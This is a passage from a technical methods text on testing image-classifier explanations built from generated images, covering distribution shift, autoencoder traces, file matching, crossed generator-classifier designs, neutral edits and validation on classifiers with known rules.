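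The choice of comparison photographs also matters. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained a network to tell which of three large image collections a picture came from. It was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Average colour alone gave 48.5%, partly because one collection, YFCC, is darker than the others. They then trained a separate diffusion model on each collection, without captions. A network could identify the training collection behind a generated image 77.6% of the time, so a diffusion model's images seem to share much of the look of its training images. This network was itself trained on generated images, so part of its accuracy may come from accidental differences between the three models.

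They also captioned images from all three collections and used a single generator, SDXL-Turbo, to make new images from the captions. Sorting accuracy was then 58.1%, close to the 63.8% that a language model achieved from the captions alone. The generated images kept the subjects of the originals but lost most of the other differences between the collections. A generator's images can therefore look realistic next to one set of photographs and unusual next to another. The most useful comparison set is photographs like those the target classifier will handle in use.

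### How a shift hides effects or creates them

For any prompt, let the shift be the classifier's average score on the generated images minus its average score on photographs of the same things. Then

prompt effect = score difference between the matching photographs + (shift with the new words − shift without them)

A shift that adds the same amount to every score cancels out. But scores must lie between 0 and 1, so a constant shift in log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a score p, is often more realistic. In the next invented example, a collar always raises the log odds by 1. One generator's polished style raises the log odds of all its images by 4, and another's unusual textures lower them by 4.

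| Images | Score without collar | Score with collar | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Polished generated images | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Generated images with unusual textures | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The classifier responds to collars the same way in every row, but the effect measured on generated images is less than a tenth of the effect measured on photographs. An experimenter who recorded only whether the score passed 0.5 would see collars change the answer on photographs but never on generated images.

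Comparing log odds instead of scores recovers the difference of 1 in all three rows, but it requires precise outputs. If a commercial service rounds to two decimal places, scores of 0.997 and 0.999 both become 1.00 and can't be told apart. The comparison also requires the shift to be roughly constant in log odds, which a real classifier doesn't guarantee. Using images that score in the middle of the range is safer. For example, both prompts could specify a smaller or partly hidden dog.

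A shift that depends on the prompt can instead make a classifier seem to use a feature it ignores. Suppose a classifier ignores crowns, but gives dogs a "pet" score of 0.8 in pictures that look like photographs and 0.6 in illustrations. The generator produces illustrations 5% of the time for "a dog" and 40% of the time for "a dog wearing a crown", because crowned dogs appear mostly in cartoons and greeting cards. The average score is 0.79 for the first prompt and 0.72 for the second, so crowns seem to lower the "pet" score by 0.07.

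Style is a confounding attribute here, and the experimenter can label and adjust for it in the same way as the background. Beginning both prompts with "a photo of" should reduce the problem, but the experimenter still has to check the labels to confirm that it did. Adding any detail to a prompt may instead make the pictures look more photographic, because some models drift towards art when a prompt is short.

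### Comparing accuracy and calibration

The first test needs photographs that the classifier did not train on and generated images of the same classes. The experimenter compares the classifier's accuracy on the two sets. Prompt adherence must be checked before this comparison, because otherwise an image of a building site generated for the bird "crane" will count as the classifier's mistake.

Calibration is how closely a classifier's scores match how often its labels are correct. Suppose labels with a score near 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time on photographs but 97% of the time on generated images. The classifier is then underconfident on the generated images, and a threshold chosen on photographs will give a different error rate on them.

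*CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for testing classifiers under gradually changing conditions such as snow, measured the accuracy of an ImageNet-trained classifier on 200 Stable Diffusion images for each of 100 ImageNet classes. It also measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of image features in two sets. Images were closer to ImageNet when the prompt used a made-up word learned from ImageNet pictures, much like the dataset word that TIME learns, than when the prompt was "A picture of a" followed by the class name. Using such a word is a practical way to reduce the shift, although words learned for each class can bring in confounding attributes, as TIME's can.

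Low accuracy on generated images is a clear warning that the classifier may not recognise the objects at all, in which case its response to a collar is weak evidence of how it treats photographs. High accuracy is less informative. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on photographs performed comparatively well on generated images, even those from models whose images were poor training data. Clear, centred objects are easy to recognise, and they are also the most likely to push scores close to 1.

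The comparison also needs enough images. With 200 of each kind and accuracy near 80%, the difference has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points could easily go undetected.

Even identical accuracy wouldn't show that the classifier uses the same features on both kinds of image. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "dog" if it can make out either the fur or the outline of the head. The fur is clear in 90% of photographs of dogs. The outline is clear in only half of the photographs, all of which also show the fur clearly. The generator smooths the fur so much that it is never clear, but draws a clear outline in 90% of its images of dogs. The classifier is right 90% of the time on both kinds of image.

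Hiding the outline leaves accuracy on photographs at 90%, because the fur is enough, but reduces accuracy on generated images to zero. An explanation based on the generated images would be that the classifier depends on the shape of the head and ignores fur, which is the opposite of what happens on photographs.

The example is extreme, but a shift in that direction is plausible because the generators in these tests preserved shape better than texture. None of these studies tested whether photo-trained classifiers rely more on shape in generated images. An accuracy check, such as DEPICT's, can rule out a gross failure, but determining whether the classifier uses a feature in both kinds of image requires changing that feature in both. Similar concept vectors for real and synthetic examples don't show this either, because a classifier can represent a concept without using it for a particular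 label.

### Comparing score distributions

Photographs and generated images can have matching averages and accuracies but different distributions of scores. If photographs of dogs score anywhere from 0.55 to 0.99 and generated dogs nearly all score above 0.99, the classifier may label them all correctly, but only the photographs leave room for a collar to raise the score. A histogram of each set's scores shows this difference. If the classifier returns enough decimal places, a histogram of the log odds also shows differences between 0.99 and 0.9999.

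Plotting each prompt separately helps show whether the shift is uniform. It looks uniform if both generated sets are the same distance to the right of the photographs. A second peak in only one set suggests that part of that set differs in style or content. In the crown example, the plain set would have a small group of scores near 0.6, and the crown set would have a much larger one. Opening ten images from that group would probably reveal the illustrations.

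A narrow distribution can mean that the images vary little or that the classifier ignores how they vary. Similar distributions are also ambiguous, because the classifier could produce the same spread of scores on both kinds of image for different reasons, as in the example with fur and outlines. When the distributions differ, the plot doesn't show whether the cause is composition, lighting, texture or the way the program saved the files. The remaining two tests separate some of these causes.

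### Passing photographs through the encoder and decoder

Most current generators remove noise from a compressed version of the image rather than from the pixels, and a network called the decoder then turns the result into pixels. The decoder is paired with an encoder, which compresses images, and the two together are called an autoencoder. Every image from such a generator has been through the decoder, unlike a photograph from a camera, so the traces the decoder leaves are part of the shift.

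To isolate them, the experimenter sends photographs through the same autoencoder and changes nothing else:

1. Encode a photograph, without adding noise and without using a prompt.
2. Decode the result straight away.
3. Save the original and the copy in the same format and at the same size.
4. Score both with the target classifier and record the difference for each pair.

Because each copy shows the same scene as its original, content and composition can't explain a difference in score. The total shift then splits into two parts:

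generated − photographs = (copies − photographs) + (generated − copies)

If the averages are 0.70 for photographs, 0.68 for copies and 0.85 for generated images, the decoder lowers the score by 0.02 and everything else raises it by 0.17.

People usually can't see what the decoder changed. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) found no visible difference in content between photographs and their copies, but the copies' frequency content resembled that of generated images. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (Rajan, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) used pairs like these to train detectors of generated images. Since both pictures in a pair show the same thing, the detector is less likely to learn from accidental differences in subject.

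The same traces affect edited photographs, because many image editors pass the whole picture through the autoencoder. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) attributes about 97% of the change in frequency content in unedited regions to this step. So when an editor is used to change only a dog's collar, the traces left in the rest of the picture can also change the classifier's score a little.

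Experiments by Adamkiewicz and colleagues suggest that decoder traces are usually a small part of the shift. Classifiers trained on photographs had 73.0% accuracy on untouched photographs. Accuracy fell to 70.6% when the training photographs were first passed through the Flux autoencoder, and to 19.3% when the training images were generated by Flux-dev. The decoder step therefore accounted for 2.4 of the 53.7 points lost. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it accounted for 2.5 of 27.5 points. However, training a classifier on altered images is different from showing them to a classifier that has already been trained.

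The changes an autoencoder makes to an image matter more when the classifier depends on fine detail. When the experiment kept only high frequencies, accuracy fell from 51.6% to about 37% with each of the three autoencoders tested, compared with a drop of less than two points when it kept only low frequencies. So a classifier of skin lesions or fabric is at greater risk than one that separates dogs from buses.

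Medical images need an extra check because the decoder may remove details that a diagnosis depends on. *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) describes one for chest X-rays. A radiologist compared 100 originals with their copies on a five-point scale, where lower grades meant that the errors could affect a diagnosis. The researchers also compared how a classifier represented the two versions in its intermediate layers. An expert can do the first comparison in an afternoon without the access to the network that the second requires.

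The experimenter should use the exact version of the autoencoder that the generator uses. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) examines how much an image changes on a further pass through an autoencoder. Images produced by that autoencoder's decoder hardly change, while photographs change more. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of photographs, the test identified 94% to 100% of the images from each of four Stable Diffusion versions when it used the exact decoder, but only 7% to 42% when it used nearly identical ones. For SDXL, it identified 7% of the images with the first autoencoder version Pandey tried and all of them with another version from the same official repository.

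A slightly wrong autoencoder doesn't necessarily ruin the test. Pandey measured how recognisable the trace is, which may have little to do with how strongly it affects a target classifier. In the experiment by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, three different autoencoders reduced accuracy by nearly the same amount. If a commercial generator's autoencoder is secret, testing with two or three public ones gives a rough idea of the classifier's sensitivity. Generators that work directly on pixels have no autoencoder to test.

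Pandey also used a control worth copying. Passing a photograph through the autoencoder smooths it slightly, so he blurred another copy of each photograph until it had lost as much detail as the decoded one, measured by average pixel error. If the target classifier's score changes equally for both copies, the classifier is probably responding to lost detail in general. If the score changes only for the decoded copy, the decoder has added or removed something more specific.

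The test leaves out everything the generator does before decoding. The copies keep the photograph's composition, lighting and variety, so they can't show the effect of changing any of those. They may also understate the loss of texture. *Order within Chaos* (2026), a paper on finding edited regions in photographs, assumes that denoising removes fine variation beyond what the autoencoder removes. If this is right, generated dogs have smoother fur than decoded photographs of dogs, and a classifier can pass the encode-and-decode test and still respond to the smoothness. Peng and colleagues passed all their images through one shared autoencoder and found that the four generators were still perfectly distinguishable, so the decoder can't be the only source of their differences.

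### Matching resolution and compression

Some of the apparent shift may come from differences in file format and image size. Downloaded photographs are usually JPEGs in many sizes, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Generators often produce uncompressed square images. The classifier's software then resizes every image to a standard size, perhaps 224 × 224 pixels, and shrinking a large image affects its sharpness differently from shrinking a small one.

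Such differences have misled researchers before. In Chameleon, a benchmark for detecting generated images, Pandey found that all 14,863 real images were 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 generated images was. A program could classify nearly every image correctly from its width alone. Compression can affect scores too. When Pandey re-saved real photographs as medium-quality JPEGs, his detectors wrongly flagged 14.9% to 18.6% of them as generated, compared with 5% before.

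The experimenter should convert both kinds of image to the same size, shape and colour format, save them with the same JPEG settings, and repeat the comparisons of accuracy and scores. If the gap disappears, file handling was probably responsible. The match is never perfect, because the photographs have often already been compressed and this cannot be undone, so it is better to start from lightly compressed originals.

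The method used to match image sizes can change which detector does better. Pandey compared generated images with camera photographs that were several times larger. When he shrank each photograph to the generated image's size, his detector found 4.4 percentage points more of the generated images than a competing one. When he instead cropped the middle of each photograph to that size, his detector found 9.7 points fewer. Shrinking a photograph makes it sharper and alters its texture. Cropping avoids this but may leave only a patch of grass. Either method can bias the comparison, so a conclusion that holds under both is more convincing.

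Matching can also remove a real difference. Resizing and recompression weaken the decoder's traces, and Pandey's detectors missed many more generated images afterwards. Matched files are the right test if the target classifier normally receives compressed web pictures. If it receives untouched images, the experimenter should report the unmatched scores as well. Matched files will still differ in what the generator drew, including the centred dog and the plain background.

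### Whether a response to style is an error

Suppose the tests show that a classifier gives generated images a higher "pet" score because of their soft light and smooth fur. The classifier does respond to these pictures this way, so the finding shouldn't be automatically discarded as an artifact. Whether it is useful depends on where the classifier will be used.

A website that sorts uploaded pictures will receive generated images, illustrations and heavily retouched photographs as well as ordinary snapshots. If its classifier scores dogs lower when they look like cartoons, that is a real weakness, and an experiment that reveals it is useful to the website's owner. A hospital's classifier should receive nothing but scans from known machines, so its response to decoder traces matters only because it interferes with measuring something else.

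Many cases lie between these two. Studio portraits of dogs also have soft light, a blurred background and the dog in the middle. A classifier's response to those properties may well carry over to studio photographs, and the experimenter could test this on a few. Decoder traces are less likely to appear in camera pictures, although photographs edited with a generator will contain them.

An explanation is wrong if it attributes the classifier's response to the wrong property or the wrong images. For the invented classifier, it is false that crowns lower the score; the correct explanation is that illustrations from this generator score 0.2 lower than its photographic pictures. The correct explanation is also more useful for improving the classifier, because the remedy would be to train on more illustrations, and photographs of dogs in crowns would not help.

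## Varying the generator and the classifier separately

Attribute labels and comparisons with photographs mostly reveal differences that the experimenter thought to check. Giving the same prompts to a different generator, or the same images to a different classifier, can reveal others, because any change in the result that is too large to be chance must come from the replacement.

The reasoning behind these controls comes from experimental design. Researchers have tried several of them on image classifiers and models that answer questions about pictures, but none of the studies below combined them to separate a generator's bias from a classifier's behaviour.

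### The same prompts through a second generator

The invented classifier from the earlier example ignores collars but scores dogs higher indoors. With generator A, adding the word "collar" to the prompt raises the share of indoor scenes from 40% to 80%, and the prompt effect is 0.16. Generator B draws half the dogs indoors under both prompts, so the prompt effect is zero. The classifier and the prompts are the same in both runs, which points to generator A as the source of the 0.16.

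An effect can also disappear for other reasons. Generator B may have left out the collars, or its polished images may push every score so close to 1 that a collar can't raise it. It may also draw every dog indoors, which would hide the effect if the classifier uses collars only outdoors. The experimenter should compare the two generators' collar counts, backgrounds and score distributions before concluding that generator A caused the effect.

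Chance can also make a prompt effect seem to disappear when the generator changes. Suppose the effect is 0.07 with one generator and 0.05 with the other, each with a standard error of 0.03. Only the 0.07 is more than twice its standard error, so an experimenter might report that the effect disappeared with the second generator. But the two effects differ by only 0.02, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.03² + 0.03²) = 0.042, so the results are no evidence that the generators differ.

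In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) compared three generators on 41 concepts with four image classifiers. They used Visual-TCAV, which represents a concept as a direction in a classifier's internal activity. The method derived this direction from the generated images, then used photographs of a class to estimate the concept's importance for that class. The results therefore show how the choice of generator changes an explanation, but not how it changes a prompt effect.

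| Concept and class | Examples from photographs | Flux | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloister, for "church" | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.015 | 0.054 |
| Chequered, for "crossword puzzle" | 0.086 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.076 |
| Feline, for "leopard" | 0.125 | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.038 |

Cloisters appear five times as important with Flux's images as with GPT-Image-1's. For "feline", the three generators give similar importance values, but all are less than half the value from photographs, so agreement between generators is weak evidence that photographs would give the same result.

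Each generator differed from the photograph-based value by about 0.04 on average across all the concepts. The problem with cloisters isn't visible in that average, so the comparison has to be made for the specific concept in question. The published values are also averages over the four classifiers, which varied a lot, so they don't show whether changing the generator affects every classifier equally.

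### The same images through a reference classifier

A reference classifier scores the same images as the target classifier, so any difference between their results must come from the classifiers. How the experimenter should interpret that difference depends on what they know about the reference classifier.

Suppose the reference responds to neither collars nor backgrounds. On generator A's images, it shows no effect, while the target shows an effect of 0.16 because it responds to the living rooms in the backgrounds. The experimenter might wrongly conclude that the images are well matched and that the target uses collars. A null result from the reference shows only that the differences between the images did not change its average score.

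If the reference classifier also shows an effect, both classifiers probably respond to something that differs between the image sets, which could be the collar or the background.

A reference classifier is more informative if it can't be using the concept. For example, a network trained to recognise types of rooms and landscapes from pictures without dogs shouldn't respond much to a collar. If its scores change when the prompt mentions a collar, the generator has probably changed the scene as well. The experimenter can be even more certain of what the reference uses if it is a classifier with a known rule.

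Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026), in *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, applied this idea to edited retinal scans. The edits were supposed to change only the signs of an eye disease, so the outputs of two reference classifiers should not have changed. One judged whether two scans showed the same eye, and the other predicted the patient's sex. All three editing methods produced realistic scans and had similar success in changing the disease. However, when the researchers chose settings only for realism and success, clinically trained readers judged that scans edited with one method, SDEdit, showed a different eye more often than the same eye. With all three methods, stronger edits preserved less of the patient's identity.

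Posada and colleagues also allowed for the reference classifier's own errors by counting only cases in which it had correctly matched two real scans of the same eye. An experimenter can do the same with a scene classifier by leaving out photographs that it misclassifies before they are edited.

*CASL* (2026), a paper on controlling diffusion models, proposes summarising such checks in one number, which compares how much an edit changes a classifier's score for the intended attribute with how much it changes scores for other attributes. The number helps in choosing an editor, but an experimenter also needs the separate values, because a small side effect matters if the target classifier is very sensitive to it.

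A classifier that has learned nothing can serve as a baseline for methods that use the classifier to guide the edit. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) applied one such method to seven classifiers, including a random one, and predicted that the random one would produce no meaningful changes. If edits guided by a random classifier still gave cats dog ears, that change must have come from the generator.

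### Crossing two generators with two classifiers

The experimenter can combine both replacements in a crossed design, in which each classifier scores the images from each generator. In another invented example, the target and reference classifiers both add 0.04 to the score for a collar. For an indoor scene, the target adds 0.30 and the reference adds 0.05. When the prompt mentions a collar, generator A raises the share of indoor images by 0.4, and generator B leaves it unchanged.

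Under the linear formula, the prompt effect in each cell is 0.04 plus the classifier's response to indoor scenes times the change in their share. For the target and generator A, this is 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.16.

| Prompt effect | Target classifier | Reference classifier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Generator B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 |

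The main effect of the generator is the difference between the row averages, 0.11 − 0.04 = 0.07. The main effect of the classifier is the difference between the column averages, 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. The interaction measures how much more the choice of generator matters for the target than for the reference:

interaction = (0.16 − 0.04) − (0.06 − 0.04) = 0.10

The collar's own effect, 0.04, cancels out of both the generator's main effect and the interaction. The interaction is then the difference between the classifiers' responses to indoor scenes, 0.25, multiplied by the difference between the generators' changes in indoor share, 0.4. An interaction like this suggests that the generators change some attribute by different amounts and that the target is more sensitive to it than the reference. It doesn't identify the attribute, so the experimenter still has to label the images to learn that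 it is the background.

A table without an interaction can still contain a confound. If generator B also raised the indoor share by 0.4, the target would show 0.16 and the reference 0.06 with both generators. The generator's main effect and the interaction would both be zero, yet 0.12 of the target's 0.16 would come from the background.

Crossed designs need many images. If each of the four prompt effects has an independent standard error of 0.03, the interaction has a standard error of 0.06, so even the interaction of 0.10 in this example could be due to chance. Because both classifiers score the same images, the experimenter can get a more precise estimate by subtracting one classifier's score from the other's for each image and analysing the differences. If the classifiers tend to score the same images highly, much of the random variation cancels.

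Two classifiers with the same response in log odds can also show an interaction in raw scores if one gives scores closer to 0 or 1. The table is worth calculating on both scales, and an interaction that appears on only one calls for caution.

### What generators and classifiers have in common

An effect that persists with a second generator may still come from a bias that both generators share. If collars and living rooms often appear together in web captions, two generators trained on web images can both learn the association. They may also use the same text encoder, such as CLIP, which both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux.1-dev use. A second generator from a different developer, with a different text encoder, is a better choice than a newer version of the first. Even then, the training images may overlap, and developers of commercial generators often don't disclose them.

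The generator can also share training data with the target classifier. *CoLa-DCE* (2024) explains ImageNet classifiers with a diffusion model also trained on ImageNet, and notes that the two could have learned similar shortcuts. It adds that their tasks differ, since the classifier learned to separate classes and the diffusion model learned to represent the images. This difference offers limited protection against shared shortcuts, because a model that represents its training images well also reproduces the correlations between their attributes.

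The linear formula shows why shared data could make a confound larger. Suppose ten attributes each contribute 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are unrelated, the contributions partly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.03. If the classifier and the generator learned the same associations, for example linking collars, sofas and hands holding leads with pets, the contributions would tend to have the same sign and could add up to 0.10. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

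A shared text encoder is another possible link between the generator and the classifier, because CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the text of each label. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) studied two classifiers with the same text encoder. One was OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP. The other was built from Stable Diffusion 2 and works by adding noise to the image, then choosing the label whose text best helps the model predict that noise. Fathi and colleagues chose this pair so that differences in their results would reflect the classification methods instead of the text encoding.

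One experiment tested whether each classifier could match a colour to the right object in an image of two differently coloured fruits or vegetables. With natural colours, OpenCLIP chose the other object's colour in 86.7% of cases, and the diffusion classifier did so in 64%. When the objects had unusual colours, such as an orange strawberry, these error rates fell to 36.1% and 33.9%. A generator and a classifier that share an encoder can therefore make the same kind of mistake, although similar training images could also explain the similarity.

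Despite sharing an encoder with OpenCLIP, the diffusion classifier lost far more accuracy when the backgrounds changed. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a shared encoder ruins an explanation, or that a different encoder makes the systems independent.

A crossed design offers a partial test. The experimenter could use one generator with a CLIP encoder and one without, and score both sets of images with a CLIP classifier and an unrelated one. An unusually large effect when both the generator and the classifier use CLIP would be a reason to suspect the encoder. It wouldn't prove that the encoder was responsible, because the two generators would also differ in training data and design.

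### Pairs of images from one seed

Running both prompts from the same seed often gives two images with a similar layout. The experimenter can then subtract the scores within each pair. If scores under each prompt have a standard deviation s, and the two scores in a pair have a correlation r, the standard error for n pairs is

standard error = s × √(2 × (1 − r) / n)

With s = 0.25 and 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.035 if the scores are unrelated and 0.022 if their correlation is 0.6. At a correlation of 0.6, the 100 pairs give the same precision as 250 unrelated images per prompt.

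But pairing doesn't remove the confound. Over many seeds, the generator still places more of the dogs indoors with the collar prompt, so the average difference remains 0.16.

Comparing images in pairs helps to find a confound mainly because the experimenter can see what changed in each pair. Suppose that in 100 pairs, 40 dogs are indoors in both images, 20 are outdoors in both, and 40 are indoors only when the prompt mentions a collar. For the classifier that ignores collars, the score doesn't change in the 60 pairs with the same background and changes by 0.4 in the other 40, so the average change is 0.16.

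Looking only at the 60 pairs with unchanged backgrounds removes the background effect, but those pairs may be unusual. For instance, the generator may have kept the background because the collar is tiny. Other attributes can also change while the background stays the same. The experimenter should therefore report how many pairs were left out and check the collars in the pairs that were kept.

Some methods keep more of the image fixed than a shared seed does. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) used prompt-to-prompt editing, which reuses part of the generator's internal record of the original image's layout. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports that edited photographs keep more of the original than newly generated images do.

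The seed can still affect an edited photograph. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), the same method added or removed different features of the same image when run with five different seeds. Running several seeds per photograph will show whether a result depends on one particular edit.

Pairs that differ in one concept should also help when the experimenter doesn't yet know what a model responds to. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, 2026) tested this on features inside image models. They gave a language model images that strongly activated a feature, along with contrasting images, and asked it to describe the feature. They then measured how well the description predicted the feature's activity on other images. The table compares scores using ordinary images in which the feature was weak with scores using generated pairs designed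 to differ only in the feature. A score of 50 is chance.

| Images | Language model | Ordinary contrasting images | Generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces | GPT-4.1 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| Synthetic faces | Qwen3-VL | 66.9 | 64.7 |
| Tissue samples | GPT-4.1 | 68.4 | 60.5 |
| Satellite images | GPT-4.1 | 69.6 | 65.2 |

Meissen and colleagues conclude that generated pairs help with local features that can be added or removed, such as glasses, but not with properties of a whole image, such as open water. This plausibly explains the differences between the datasets, but even on faces the pairs helped only one of the two language models. Meissen and colleagues also tried choosing the real images closest to the intended contrast, which did worse than choosing at random. They suggest that real images differing in only one concept are rare.

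### Neutral edits

An editor can change the score simply by processing a photograph. To estimate this effect, the experimenter makes a neutral edit, which uses the same model but requests no relevant change. Suppose that adding a collar to each photograph raises the average score by 0.16, while a neutral edit of the same photographs raises it by 0.05. The corrected estimate is

0.16 − 0.05 = 0.11

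This is the concept effect only if the side effects of the two edits are alike:

corrected estimate = concept effect + (side effect of the collar edit − side effect of the neutral edit)

If drawing a collar alters more of the dog's fur and has a side effect of 0.09, the concept effect is only 0.07, but if the side effect is 0.02, the concept effect is 0.14. We can't tell from the neutral edit which case applies, because it shows only its own side effect.

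The simplest control is to tell the image editor to leave the image unchanged. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) did this with Qwen-Image-Edit on 500 photographs. A vision-language model judged whether a sentence followed from each picture, contradicted it, or did neither. The researchers measured half the sum of the absolute changes in the model's three probabilities after the edit.

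| When the model gave its answer | Neutral edit | Removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.035 | 0.096 |
| After written reasoning | 0.079 | 0.138 |

Removing an object had a clearly larger effect than the neutral edit, so editing artifacts can't explain the whole effect of removal. But when the model answered immediately, the neutral edit produced a shift more than a third as large and changed the model's top answer for 3.6% of the photographs. When the model reasoned first, the shift was more than half as large, and the top answer changed for 8.0%.

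The correction has to use signed changes, preferably calculated for each photograph. Subtracting these figures would not give a corrected concept effect, because they ignore the direction of the changes. Suppose a collar raises the score by 0.16, and editing alone raises it by 0.05 for half the photographs and lowers it by 0.05 for the other half. The editing changes cancel out, so the average change after adding a collar is 0.16, which is already correct. Subtracting 0.05, the average size of the change after a neutral edit, would wrongly reduce the estimate to 0.11.

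The choice of neutral edit can also change the conclusion. Prabhu and colleagues tested four classifiers on photographs from 15 ImageNet classes. They compared accuracy on the original photographs, reconstructions with no requested change, edits that replaced a random word in the caption, and edits that deliberately changed one aspect of the scene but not the labelled object.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
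|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Random word replaced | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
| One aspect deliberately changed | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

The reconstructions barely affected accuracy, and Prabhu and colleagues took this as evidence that the generation process wasn't causing the losses. However, a classifier's score can fall from 0.95 to 0.70 without changing its answer, so an experimenter who explains scores should compare scores as well as accuracy.

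For CLIP, the deliberate edits reduced accuracy by 7.6 points compared with the reconstructions, but by less than 2 points compared with the random-word edits. For ResNet-50, the losses were 5.9 and 4.8 points. Neither comparison is ideal, because a reconstruction may alter the image less than a real edit, and a random word may change something the classifier legitimately uses. CLIP was also used to tune and filter the edits, which could have affected its results, but the table can't show whether it did.

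A matched control edit changes the same part of the image as the edit being tested, and in a similar way. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, used such controls to study how easily vision-language models are misled about which objects are present. To test the influence of written text, they measured the error rate after pasting a sentence onto the image that denied the object was there, then subtracted the error rate for a sentence that said it was. The subtraction should largely cancel any general effect of pasting text. But the agreeing sentence may also help the model, so the result measures the difference between the effects of the two sentences, not the harm from the denial alone.

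Mohammad and Younis also used placebo edits to check their method of erasing objects. On two models, the placebo edits moved the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. That share was much larger in the test with Qwen-Image-Edit, so the experimenter needs to measure it for each editor and classifier. For collars, a matched control could redraw the same strip of neck as plain fur, with the same editor settings.

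### Side effects that a neutral edit misses

Some side effects come from the generator's associations with the concept itself. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also changed the person's apparent gender and made the body more muscular. Changing "people" to "athletes" also changed the people's apparent race. A request to leave the photograph unchanged would not trigger these associations, so subtracting the effect of that request would not remove these side effects.

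Side effects can also depend on who is in the picture. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found more unrequested changes in edits of men, especially dark-skinned men, than in edits of women. A correction averaged over everyone would be too small for some groups and too large for others, so the experimenter should calculate one for each group.

Two checks can show whether edits are comparable. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) aligns the original and edited images, because editors can shift a whole scene slightly, then maps where the picture changed and compares this with the intended region. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) prompts a model to make separate lists of visible changes that weren't requested and requested changes that are missing. Applying these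 checks to both the collar edits and the neutral edits would show whether one kind alters more than the other. Neither check can rule out changes too subtle to see.

Editing in both directions provides another estimate. Suppose adding collars raises the average score by 0.16, and removing them from other photographs lowers it by 0.06. If editing has the same side effect in both directions, and collars have the same effect in both groups of photographs, then

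concept effect = (0.16 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.11

side effect = (0.16 − 0.06) / 2 = 0.05

This design needs no neutral edit, but the case for it rests on reasoning about experimental design, and none of these studies tested it for explaining classifiers. It also has the same weakness with associations. If the editor makes an animal look more like a dog when adding a collar and less like one when removing it, that change reverses along with the collar, so its effect is still included in the 0.11.

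## Testing the method on classifiers whose rule is known

Attribute labels, a second generator and neutral edits each check one part of the experiment, but even together they don't show how often the complete method produces a wrong explanation. An experimenter can measure this by running the method on classifiers built to use certain concepts and ignore others, then comparing the explanations with the known rules.

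One way to build a classifier with a known rule is to program the rule, for example by combining a collar detector with a formula that turns its output into a score. Another is to train a network on photographs in which the concept and the label go together, such as photographs of dogs where every dog labelled "pet" wears a collar. How well we know a programmed rule depends on how accurate the detector is. We are less certain of a trained network's rule, because the network may learn something else that fits the same photographs, such as a hand holding a lead.

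### Counting misses and false findings

A miss is a concept that the classifier uses but the method fails to report, and a false finding is a concept that the method reports but the classifier ignores. Suppose an experimenter builds 20 classifiers that use collars and 20 that ignore them. If the method reports collars for 18 of the first group and 9 of the second, its miss rate is 10% and its false-finding rate is 45%. If the experimenter tested only the first group, the method would appear to be 90% accurate.

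A false-finding rate of 45% makes the method nearly useless for searching through candidate concepts. If an ordinary classifier uses 10 of 100 candidates, the method will report 9 of those and about 40 of the other 90, so fewer than one in five reported concepts will be correct.

Published tests often leave out classifiers that ignore the concept, which are the ones that reveal generator bias. If a classifier does use collars, the method can correctly report this even when most of the measured effect comes from the background. Some classifiers that ignore collars are also poor tests. In the next invented example, the generator raises the share of indoor scenes by 0.4 when the prompt mentions a collar, and the method reports any concept with a prompt effect above 0.10.

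| What the classifier uses | Added by a collar | Added by an indoor scene | Prompt effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collars only | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | Correct report |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | Correctly no report |
| Indoor scenes only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 | False finding |

The method makes no mistakes on the first two classifiers. Only the third reveals the problem, because it ignores the concept but responds to an attribute the generator adds along with it. An audit of the generated images shows which attributes such classifiers should be built to respond to.

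The test also needs many classifiers, because zero false findings in 20 is still consistent with a true rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 classifiers with no false findings. The ignored concept should also vary between classifiers. Sixty classifiers that all ignore collars mostly test one association in one generator, much as extra seeds test only one wording of a prompt.

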